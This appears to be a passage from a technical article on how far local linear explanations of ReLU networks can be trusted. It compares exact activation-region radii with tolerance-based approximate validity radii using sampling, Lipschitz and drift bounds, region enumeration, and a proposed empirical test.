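The search should continue from the worst sampled points by projected gradient ascent, which Qin and colleagues used to search for the largest gap in the loss. For a single logit, the gradient of the signed error $f(x')-A_x(x')$ is the difference between the logit's coefficients at $x'$ and at $x$. The map drift at a point therefore also gives the direction in which the error grows. On the synthetic function, the gradient has the same sign for every feature, so one large step from almost any starting point leads to the worst corner. A single search would recover the true half-width of $1/d$ exactly.

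A steep neuron that is off at the original input is harder to find by sampling. If the three-neuron network from the first section, with $v=2$, has 784 inputs but uses only two, its approximate validity radius at a tolerance of 0.05 is 0.105, just past the third neuron's boundary. A random step in 784 dimensions moves only about 1/28 of its length along that neuron's gradient. On a sphere of radius 0.21, twice the true radius, fewer than one random point in $10^{50}$ lies far enough in that direction to exceed the tolerance. With 10,000 points per sphere, sampling would typically give a radius of around 0.8, more than seven times the true value.

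Gradient ascent from these points doesn't help, because they are all on the near side of the boundary, where the error and its gradient are both zero. Adding enough random points to cover the neighbourhood is also impractical. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) notes that covering a neighbourhood of radius $r$ to within an error $\delta$ takes on the order of $(Lr/\delta)^d$ small balls, where $d$ is the number of features and $L$ limits how fast the function can change. If $Lr/\delta$ is 10, that is $10^{10}$ balls for 10 features and $10^{784}$ for 784.

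The weights offer a better starting point. The formula for the exact radius already gives the distance $\delta_j$ from $x$ to every neuron's hyperplane. If the other neurons keep their states, neuron $j$ can cause an error of at most

$$\|c_j\|\,\|r_j\|\,(\rho-\delta_j)$$

within a Euclidean distance $\rho>\delta_j$, where $r_j$ is the gradient of its pre-activation and $c_j$ its effect on the output. One can rank the neurons by this quantity and start a gradient search just beyond the boundary of each of the top few. In the example, the third neuron comes first, and moving straight towards its boundary gives the correct radius of 0.105. In a deep network, other neurons switch along the way and change $r_j$ and $c_j$, so the ranking only suggests where to look.

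If the error at a point exceeds $\tau$, the point's distance from $x$ is an upper limit on the approximate validity radius. The error may first exceed $\tau$ much closer to $x$, so tracing the straight line from $x$ to that point, one activation boundary at a time, can lower the limit. If the search finds no such point, only a proof can show that the explanation holds throughout the searched region.

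## Proving an approximate validity radius

Anyone with the network's weights can try to prove an approximate validity radius in three ways. A Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change, gives a quick guarantee over a very small ball. A bound on the map drift can cover a larger ball. Checking every region gives the exact radius, but researchers have listed all the regions only for small networks or when few inputs vary. The work on these tools reports no proved approximate validity radius for a trained network of any size.

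### A radius from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant $l$ guarantees that moving the input a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $lr$. For a single output with coefficient vector $\alpha$, the explanation's prediction changes by at most $\|\alpha\|r$ over the same distance. The network and the explanation agree at $x$, so even if they move in opposite directions from there, the value error is at most $(\|\alpha\|+l)\,r$. Hence

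$$r_\tau(x)\;\ge\;\frac{\tau}{\|\alpha\|+l}.$$

Dhurandhar and colleagues derive this radius so that their sampling search can start from a cube that needs no queries.

In network (b), the slope is 1 at $x=0$ and rises by 0.01 at each of a hundred boundaries. The slope never exceeds 2, so $l=2$. With a tolerance of 0.05, the guaranteed radius is $0.05/3$, or about 0.017. This is more than the exact radius of 0.01 but only about 5% of the true approximate validity radius, 0.321.

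A more accurate Lipschitz constant would barely help. The network has slope $\alpha$ at $x$, so $l$ is at least $\|\alpha\|$ and the formula cannot give a radius larger than $\tau/(2\|\alpha\|)$. Even for $f(x)=x$, whose explanation is exact everywhere, it gives a radius of 0.025. The radius is this small because the formula allows for the prediction and the output moving in opposite directions, although near $x$ they move together.

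Computing the smallest valid $l$ is NP-hard, so people use upper bounds in practice. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product of the layers' norms as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, though often quite conservative, and proposes better closed-form bounds. These apply to the whole input space. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) instead bounds the Lipschitz constant within a ball around a chosen input. It splits one large matrix optimization problem into a sequence of small ones, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of layers. As the ball shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at its centre. No valid Lipschitz bound can be lower than that norm, and even a bound equal to it guarantees a radius of only about $\tau/(2\|\alpha\|)$.

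It is better to bound the Lipschitz constant of the error $f-A_x$ itself. This error is a ReLU network with an extra direct link from input to output, and its Lipschitz constant within a ball is the largest map drift in that ball.

### Bounding the drift

Let $D(r)$ be an upper bound on the map drift within distance $r$ of $x$. By the drift inequality, the explanation stays within tolerance $\tau$ up to distance $r$ if $r\,D(r)\le\tau$. In network (b), 22 boundaries lie within 0.227 of zero, so the slope in that range differs from its value at zero by at most 0.22. Since $0.227 \times 0.22$ is just under the tolerance of 0.05, 0.227 is a proved radius.

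With one hidden layer, one can get $D(r)$ by finding the neurons that can switch in the ball and adding up the sizes of their jumps. Finding these neurons is harder in a deeper network. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, give an algorithm that works through the layers in order. For each neuron $i$, it records the most that the neuron's output can change within the ball, $U_i$. It also records whether the output is certain to remain the same affine function of the input as at $x$. The pre-activation of a neuron $j$ in the next layer then changes by at most

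$$r\,\Big\|\sum_{i\ \text{certain}} w_{ji}\,\nabla a_i(x)\Big\| \;+\; \sum_{i\ \text{uncertain}} |w_{ji}|\,U_i,$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ and $\nabla a_i(x)$ is the gradient of neuron $i$'s output. If this is less than $|z_j(x)|$, neuron $j$ cannot switch anywhere in the ball. In the first layer every input is certain, so the test is the same comparison as in the formula for the exact radius. In later layers, the algorithm adds the uncertain neurons' largest possible changes together as if they always reinforced each other.

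If $C$ neurons might switch, the ball contains at most $2^C$ regions, but the actual number can be far smaller. For network (b) and a radius of 0.227, the bound is about 4.2 million regions, while the ball contains 23. Zhu and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks with two or three hidden layers, using balls of radius 0.4 around MNIST images of the digits 0 and 4. To limit computation, they used 1,000 images in each dataset and shrank them to 6 by 6 pixels.

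In a deep network, each neuron's gradient and effect depend on the states of the others, so knowing which neurons can switch is not enough to bound the drift. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the Jacobian. The method first finds lower and upper limits for every pre-activation over the ball. A neuron whose limits have the same sign keeps its state, and any other neuron's mask entry can take any value from 0 to 1. The method then works back from the output, using these masks to bound every entry of the Jacobian throughout the ball.

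The difficult step is multiplying an uncertain effect by an uncertain mask entry. Suppose a neuron's effect on the output lies between $-1.5$ and $1.5$. The earlier method RecurJac lets the product take any value in that range. But if the effect is $-1.5$, the product cannot be positive. Shi and colleagues therefore replace the constant upper limit of 1.5 with a sloping line, which is 0 when the effect is $-1.5$ and 1.5 when it is 1.5. They prove that no other straight-line limit is tighter.

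They use the results to calculate Lipschitz constants, but using them to bound map drift takes little extra work. Each Jacobian entry drifts by at most the distance from its value at $x$ to its lower or upper bound, whichever is farther. Summing these distances over the input features bounds the drift for one output when the distance between inputs is measured as the largest change in any single feature.

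The table shows their Lipschitz bounds, averaged over 100 test images per dataset, without the optional refinement described below. Each number is an upper bound on how much any output can change per unit of input distance, where distance is the largest change in any pixel. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time per image |
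|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, four layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, four layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10, six layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, six layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

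The bounds can be very tight in tiny networks. For one with 16 inputs and 32 neurons per hidden layer, Shi and colleagues computed a bound of 12.28 in 7 seconds, and an exact method found the true value, 12.13, in 16 seconds. For the fully connected MNIST network, they refined the bound by repeatedly splitting the problem into two cases, with a chosen neuron on or off. After 52 seconds, the average bound had fallen from 688 to 397, so the first average was at least 73% too high.

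These numbers are far too large for a useful Lipschitz radius. With a tolerance of 0.2 on a logit and pixel values between 0 and 1, a constant of 18,638 guarantees the explanation only for changes of up to 1/365 of a grey level per pixel. For the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the limit is about 1/20,000 of a grey level. A drift bound would give a larger radius if most of the constant came from the slope at the image, but it would not help much if most came from loose limits on neurons that might switch. The published averages do not separate these two contributions.

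### Checking every region

Within one region, the difference between the network and the explanation is affine. If the ball is a cube, one can find the largest error in the region by solving two linear programs, which optimize a linear function under linear constraints. One program maximizes the signed error and the other minimizes it, and both keep the input inside the region and the cube. Dhurandhar and colleagues write down these two programs to describe the range of errors in a piece of the network, not as a method of proof. But solving them for every region in the cube gives the exact worst error. (For a Euclidean ball, the limit on distance is quadratic, but the problem remains convex and solvers can handle it.)

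A small change gives the radius directly. In each region, we compute the smallest distance from $x$ at which the signed error reaches $\tau$ or $-\tau$. The smallest of these distances is the approximate validity radius. In network (b), the error stays below 0.05 up to $x=0.32$. It then rises from 0.0496 at $x=0.32$ to 0.0528 at $x=0.33$, reaching 0.05 at about $x=0.321$.

Most of the computation goes into listing the regions. Vincent and Schwager's algorithm moves from one region to the next, and must first find each region's faces. This may require solving one linear program for every hidden neuron, although a quick preliminary test can remove up to 90% of the redundant constraints.

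A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons had 248 regions, while a model of an aircraft taxiing under camera control, also with two inputs, had 93,298. Listing the aircraft model's regions took 44 hours, about 1.7 seconds per region. Vincent and Schwager report that networks with only a few hundred neurons can have 100,000 to a million regions in the set of inputs under study. They know of no method that reliably estimates the number without listing the regions.

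Searching outwards from one region can reveal a failure early. Vincent and Schwager checked a safety property of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons. They found a violation in 0.01 seconds for two networks that violated the property, while the proofs for two that satisfied it took 20 and 32 seconds. Similarly, a single region in which the error exceeds $\tau$ puts an upper limit on the approximate validity radius, but a proof that the error stays within $\tau$ throughout a ball has to cover every region that touches the ball.

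Dethise and Canini, in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks* (2024), list regions with a mixed-integer program that represents each neuron's state with a binary variable. The solver finds an activation pattern that some input in the chosen range produces, and a new constraint excludes that pattern. The search repeats until no patterns remain. Each pattern comes with its affine map and the region where that map is exact.

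Dethise and Canini's examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes to analyze, and they found that a network's size is a poor guide to the time required. One example was a video-streaming controller with 25 inputs and 896 hidden neurons, but they varied only two inputs and fixed the other 23 at their averages. An analysis like this can find errors that limit the approximate validity radius, but it cannot prove a radius for all 25 inputs. They say their method does not apply to computer vision or language models.

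Finding the radius does not require listing the patterns. The difference $f-A_x$ is linear in the program's variables, so a solver can maximize it directly and skip groups of patterns that cannot produce a larger error than the worst found so far. This could save a lot of work, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons that can switch.

### Why cheap bounds miss cancellation

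A bound that adds the absolute sizes of the slope changes gives networks (a) and (b) the same radius, 0.227, because it allows for a drift of 0.22 within that distance in both. But the slope changes in (a) alternate in sign, and its true radius is unlimited.

The table compares the methods on all three one-input networks. Network (c) has a single boundary at 0.5, where the slope rises by 2.

| Method | (a) | (b) | (c) |
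|---|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz constant from layer norms | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.0125 |
| Drift bound from absolute jumps | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.5 |
| The same drift bound, integrated | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.525 |
| Every region checked | unlimited | 0.321 | 0.525 |

For the fourth row, one bounds the drift at many distances instead of applying the largest drift to the whole path. The value error at distance $r$ is then at most

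$$\int_0^r D(s)\,ds.$$

This gives the true radius for (b) and (c), where all the jumps have the same sign. It doesn't remove the error for (a), which comes from ignoring the signs.

Bounding the Jacobian from above and below, as Shi and colleagues do, partly accounts for the signs. In network (a), the upward jumps affect only the upper limit on the slope and the downward jumps only the lower limit, so the drift bound is about half as large and the radius rises to 0.313, or 0.447 with the integral. The radius is still finite because the bound treats each neuron's state as independent of the others. It allows for an input at which every neuron with an upward jump is on and every neuron with a downward jump is off. No such input exists beyond $x=0.02$, because a downward jump follows each upward one.

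Splitting on individual neurons might not remove this impossible pattern. In the procedure Shi and colleagues describe, each split fixes one neuron's state and leaves the limits on the others unchanged, so the pattern would remain after every split. Enumeration excludes it because all of a region's constraints must hold at the same input.

A drift bound that ignores cancellation becomes much looser as the network widens, even though the explanation gets no worse. The earlier random network, with one hidden layer, 784 inputs and 10,000 neurons, gives an example for a ball whose radius is 1% of the input's length. By a rough calculation, about 22% of the neurons can switch somewhere in the ball, and each changes the Jacobian by about 0.01. Adding the sizes of these changes gives a drift bound of 22, about 30 times the length of the Jacobian. With a million neurons, the bound is about 220. In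 both networks, the actual drift in a typical direction is only 8% of the Jacobian's length at the edge of the ball.

### Networks of practical size

Image classifiers have too many regions to enumerate. A single straight segment in Gamba and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network crossed nearly 10,000 regions, and a ball around a CIFAR-10 image extends in 3,072 dimensions. Bound propagation is fast enough for somewhat larger networks, but its bounds can loosen at each layer. It can also handle the smooth activation functions in language models, where enumeration is impossible because there are no affine regions to list.

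Combining the two methods may work for balls slightly larger than the exact region. If bound propagation shows that at most ten neurons can switch in a ball, no more than 1,024 activation patterns are possible there. One could then solve the two linear programs for each pattern to get the exact worst error, accounting for any cancellation. The resulting radius would be proven, though it might be only a few times the exact radius.

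One can already prove weaker statements about coefficients over a useful range. Shi and colleagues trained a four-layer network to predict high income from census data. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary between its minimum and maximum in the dataset, kept the others fixed, and bounded the corresponding Jacobian entry. They proved that the score for high income always rises with weekly working hours for 98 of the 100 people, with education for 58, with age for 40 and with capital gains for only 5. These proofs establish the sign of a coefficient, not its size, and cover changes in only one feature at a time, but they are enough for a person who wants to know whether working more hours would ever lower their score.

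## Region size and approximate radius compared as measures of trust

The approximate validity radius is the better guide to how far an explanation predicts a network's output. It depends only on the function the network computes, whereas the exact radius can shrink even when that function stays the same. But the approximate radius requires choosing a tolerance, takes far more computation and does not guarantee that the explanation's coefficients hold within it. No published study appears to have tested which radius better predicts an explanation's error on nearby real inputs.

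### Same function, different exact radius

Take network (c) from the earlier comparison and add a neuron whose output weight is zero:

$$f(x) = x + 2\max(0,\,x-0.5) + 0\cdot\max(0,\,x-0.001).$$

The new neuron never affects the output. But it changes the activation pattern at $x=0.001$, so the exact radius at $x=0$ falls from 0.5 to 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.05, the approximate validity radius stays at 0.525.

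*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* distinguishes six definitions of a region in the literature. Two use activation patterns and so depend on the network's architecture and weights, while the other four depend only on the function the network computes. This suggests measuring the distance to the nearest kink in the function instead of the nearest activation boundary.

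With one hidden layer, the repair is easy. Neurons that share a boundary have proportional pre-activations, so each one's pre-activation is some multiple $k_i$ of that of a chosen neuron in the group. If $a_i$ is neuron $i$'s output weight, the group leaves no kink exactly when

$$\sum_i a_i\,|k_i| = 0.$$

One can drop such groups and take the minimum distance over the rest. But with two or more hidden layers, the paper proves that even deciding whether the function has more than one linear region is NP-hard. Computing the distance to the nearest kink is at least as hard, because that distance is infinite only if there is a single region.

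The repair does not fix the larger problem. If the new neuron's output weight is one billionth instead of zero, the function does have a kink, and the repaired radius is 0.001 again. Yet no output within distance 1 has changed by more than a billionth, and the approximate validity radius is almost unchanged.

The exact radius is more robust within a single architecture. Rolnick and Körding describe two ways to rewrite any ReLU network without changing its function. One reorders the neurons in a layer, and the other rescales weights in the way that underlies Lee and colleagues' training penalty. Neither moves a boundary, so the exact radius stays the same. Rolnick and Körding also cite a proof by Phuong and Lampert that every architecture has some networks for which these are the only possible rewritings. The exact radius is least suitable for comparing networks of different sizes. A hospital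 that replaced its network with a wider one would probably see smaller exact radii even if the predictions hardly changed.

The approximate validity radius also works for language models and other smooth networks, which have no exact regions.

### What the exact radius offers

The exact radius needs no tolerance, and computing it takes little compute unless the input has very many features. Within this radius, the value error and the map drift are both zero, so the guarantee covers the coefficients as well as the output. In some of Croce and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, the exact region of nearly every image extended to the nearest change of class, so a user of such a network hardly needs an approximate radius.

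A local affine explanation is guaranteed to be exact only within its activation region, which in an ordinary network usually contains no other real input. The exact radius could still be a rough indicator of how far to trust the explanation if small regions tended to go with large errors. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* offers some support for this. It defines local complexity as the average density of kinks over a dataset and proves a bound linking this density to the network's total variation, a measure of how much the output changes across the input space.

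An explanation should be judged by the total variation of the difference between the model and the explanation, not by that of the model itself. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* that a linear model with large coefficients has a large total variation, although a linear explanation fits it almost perfectly. Gamba and colleagues found that region counts barely correlated with deviation from a straight line, which also suggests that boundaries alone are a poor indicator of how well a linear explanation fits.

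The exact radius also varies by chance. If boundaries fall at random, with the same density around every input, the distance to the nearest one roughly follows an exponential distribution. A quarter of inputs then have an exact radius below 0.29 times the average, and another quarter above 1.39 times the average. Two inputs can therefore easily differ fivefold in exact radius even if the network behaves similarly around both. The distance to the hundredth-nearest boundary would vary by only about 10%. The formula for the exact radius already computes a distance for every neuron, so this steadier measure would take almost no extra computation, though the distances beyond the first boundary are only estimates in a deep network.

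### How a radius can look larger than it should

A developer who wants to report a large approximate validity radius can choose a tolerance that gives one. In network (a), the value error never exceeds 0.005, so the radius is unlimited at a tolerance of 0.005. At a tolerance of 0.0049, it is only 0.99. Reporting the worst error at several distances avoids this problem because readers can apply their own tolerance.

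The approximate validity radius also depends on the norm. Suppose the explanation of a 784-pixel image breaks the tolerance once the absolute pixel changes add up to more than 78.4. The radius is then 0.1 if distance is the largest change in any pixel, 2.8 if it is Euclidean, and 78.4 if it is the sum of absolute changes. The exact radius depends on the norm in the same way, so this is no reason to prefer the exact radius. With either measure, it helps to give the distance to the nearest real record in the same norm.

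The choice of output can also inflate the radius. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are $10+x$, where $x$ is the only feature, and the user asks for an explanation of the probability at $x=0$. The probability is 0.99995 and its slope is 0.000045, so $x$ appears hardly to matter. The affine approximation stays within 0.05 of the true probability until $x$ falls to about $-7.06$. But a constant prediction of 0.99995 has the same radius to two decimal places, so the coefficient adds almost nothing to the radius. In log-odds, the slope is 1 and the explanation is exact everywhere.

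A flat output can also make the exact radius misleading. The ReLU network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$ outputs 1 whenever $x$ is at least 1. At $x=5$, the explanation is just the constant 1, and its exact radius is 4.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a formal test of whether an explanation adds anything to the prediction. They start with all functions in some class that give the same prediction as the model at $x$, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity than the original set, meaning its functions are less able to fit random labels.

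By this test, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Intuitively, altering a function in a tiny neighbourhood of $x$ can give it any gradient at $x$, so knowing the gradient rules out very little about the function elsewhere. The gradient becomes informative if the function is known to have small gradients and low curvature, or if the developer attests that the explanation holds in a neighbourhood of $x$.

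There is a good argument for publishing a radius, exact or approximate, with every explanation to show how far it holds. Readers can probably infer very little about the network's behaviour on real inputs from an exact radius of 0.0006, but they could infer considerably more from a larger approximate radius with a strict tolerance.

### Values or coefficients

Accurate predictions of the output may not be enough, depending on what the user does with the explanation. Plumb and colleagues tested one common use, finding out how to change a prediction. They asked people to raise a model's predicted house price by a fixed amount, changing one feature at a time and receiving a new explanation after each change. They compared a model trained the ordinary way with one whose training also penalized the error of a line fitted around each training input.

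The 54 participants whose results counted needed an average of 8.00 steps with the penalized model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of these participants, 28 found the penalized model's explanations more useful, and 11 found the ordinary model's more useful. Most participants who preferred the penalized model commented on how well the predicted changes matched the actual ones, which suggests that value error is what matters for this task. But in the paper's other experiments, the penalty also made explanations more similar between neighbouring inputs, so the study can't separate the two effects. It also didn't measure either radius.

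Agreement in value places some limit on the coefficients. If the value error is at most $\tau$ throughout a ball of radius $r$, the average rate of change from $x$ to any point at distance $r$ is within $\tau/r$ of the explanation's prediction. For network (b), with $\tau=0.05$ and $r=0.321$, this bound is 0.156. The explanation therefore describes the effect of a large change reasonably well, even if the slope somewhere along the way is very different.

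An auditor who wants to know whether a credit score responds to age for applicants similar to $x$ needs the coefficients at those applicants. The auditor should set a limit $\kappa$ on the map drift and find the largest distance up to which it holds. In network (b), a limit of 0.1 holds up to a distance of 0.11, compared with an exact radius of 0.01. By the drift inequality, if the drift is at most $\kappa$ within distance $r$, the value error there is also at most $\kappa r$.

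Dhurandhar and colleagues mention another way to compare coefficients:

$$\frac{|\beta\cdot\alpha|}{\|\beta\|\,\|\alpha\|},$$

where $\alpha$ holds the explanation's coefficients and $\beta$ the model's coefficients at another input. A model with $p$ linear pieces can produce at most $p$ different values, so a search that had found $p$ values above the threshold could stop and certify the whole input space. In most ReLU networks, $p$ is far too large for this to help. The measure also ignores the size of the coefficients, and because of the absolute value, reversing all their signs would still give a perfect score. Map drift detects both kinds of difference.

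In practice, a region based on values may still give users some information about coefficients. In Dhurandhar and colleagues' credit data, new explanations for covered records shared more top features with the certified explanation than those for random records outside the region did. They also ranked the features more similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 against 0.61. However, the covered records were presumably also closer to the original record, so distance alone might account for the difference.

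### When another line would be better

The local affine map can be accurate at $x$ and still be the wrong line to extend. Let $T(x)$ be a triangle wave that starts at $T(0)=0$, rises to 0.01 with slope 1, falls back to 0 with slope $-1$ and repeats every 0.02. A ReLU network can compute

$$f(x) = x + T(x)$$

on any bounded interval, using one neuron for each kink.

At $x=0.005$, the slope is 2 and the local affine map is $A_x(x')=2x'$. The nearest kinks are at 0 and 0.01, so the exact radius is 0.005. With a tolerance of 0.05, the approximate validity radius is 0.05. Beyond that, the error keeps growing because the function has an average slope of 1 and the local map has a slope of 2. The line $x'+0.005$ also agrees with the function at $x=0.005$, but is never off by more than 0.005.

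At $x=0.015$ the slope is 0, so the explanation is that the feature has no effect. Its approximate validity radius is also 0.05. The two inputs are 0.01 apart, so each lies well inside the other's ball, and a tolerance of 0.05 accepts slopes of both 2 and 0 over much of the same interval. The exact radius of 0.005 is a more useful warning here, and so is a limit on map drift, which gives the same radius for any limit below 2.

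Comparing the local map with a constant explanation also reveals the problem. At $x=0.005$, a constant prediction of 0.01 ignores the feature yet stays within tolerance to a distance of 0.055, slightly farther than the local map.

Plumb and colleagues give a similar example, a wavy function whose first-order approximations at 0.4 and 0.5 are radically different. A line fitted over the interval from 0 to 1 follows the function's overall trend. They argue that users can't adjust the local map to the scale that interests them, but can fit a line over whatever range matters.

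*s-LIME* (2022) argues that LIME can produce degenerate explanations as its neighbourhood shrinks, and proposes generating neighbours differently to prevent this. A fitted line also cannot be accurate at every scale unless the model is close to linear. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any explanation of a given type can achieve. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem that however accurate such an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least $d$. The proof takes the segment from $x$ to the input with the largest error as this second neighbourhood.

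For network (b) on inputs from 0 to 1, $d$ is 0.0625 for straight lines, so no linear explanation stays within a tolerance of 0.05 over the whole interval. For the triangle wave, $d$ is only 0.005. The approximate validity radius can be used to compare fitted lines with the local map at the same tolerance, while the exact radius applies only to the local map. The comparison should also include the error at $x$, because LIME's explanations with wide regions sometimes fit poorly there.

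### Unrealistic inputs

A single input that would never occur in practice can determine the approximate validity radius. Most inputs in a ball around a photograph, for example, are the same photograph with noise added. In the earlier two-feature example, the errors cancel when both features rise together, so if the two features are always equal in real data, the explanation is exact for every real input, but the radius is still only 0.321.

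This error is at least on the safe side, because an explanation that holds throughout a ball also holds for any real inputs inside it. The full ball is also the right choice if someone might alter the inputs deliberately.

For ordinary use, one can measure the radius over realistic inputs. The simplest method is to sort held-out records by distance from $x$ and report the distance of the first whose value error exceeds the tolerance. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest searching in the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs into a few numbers and reconstructs them. A cube in that space corresponds to an irregular region of input space that should contain more realistic inputs. The result then depends on the autoencoder as well as the network being explained.

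Restricting the inputs can hide large errors outside the restriction. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* splits the average error over a neighbourhood into

$$F = pR + (1-p)E,$$

where $p$ is the probability that an input satisfies a chosen condition, $R$ is the average error when it does and $E$ the average error when it doesn't. If $p$ is 5%, even a perfect score under the condition leaves 95% of the weight on $E$. A radius measured along existing records has the same limitation, and an unusual new applicant may fall outside anything those records cover.

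### How to test the two radii directly

A direct comparison would compute both radii for many inputs and check which one better predicts the explanation's error on nearby held-out records. Gamba and colleagues' comparison of region counts with deviation comes closest, but it used paths rather than radii.

The test could use a few hundred inputs and several ReLU networks of different widths, some trained with a penalty that enlarges their regions. For each input, the researchers would calculate the exact radius by formula and estimate the approximate radius by sampling and gradient search. They would then measure value error and map drift at real records that lie at roughly the same distance from each input. They must not use these records to estimate the radii, because the approximate radius is defined by value error and reusing the same points would give it an unfair advantage.

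The comparison should also give both measures the same amount of computation. For a 784-pixel image, the exact radius takes 785 forward passes, so one version of the approximate radius should be limited to that number. The researchers should fix several tolerances in advance, each as a share of the logit's standard deviation. The main result would be the rank correlation between each radius and the later error, calculated separately within each network. Pooling the networks could be misleading, because wider networks have smaller exact radii but not necessarily larger errors.

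The test should also include the length of the gradient, the distance to the hundredth-nearest boundary and the average error at a few random points as simple baselines. If one of these predicts the error as well as the radii do, neither radius is worth much extra computation as a predictor.

The researchers could also include a fitted line, as long as they score it on new points. With fewer sample points than features, a line can fit every sample exactly and still be wrong elsewhere. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) addresses a separate question, whether lines that fit well around the training inputs also fit well around new ones. Under mild assumptions about the model's local behaviour, it bounds the gap between the average fidelity of fitted explanations on the training set and their expected fidelity on unseen inputs. The bound concerns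 averages, so it does not replace a search for the worst error around a particular input.

The exact radius could still rank the inputs as well as the approximate radius in this test. Users who only need to know which explanations to trust more could then avoid choosing a tolerance. They would still need the approximate radius to know how far each explanation holds.
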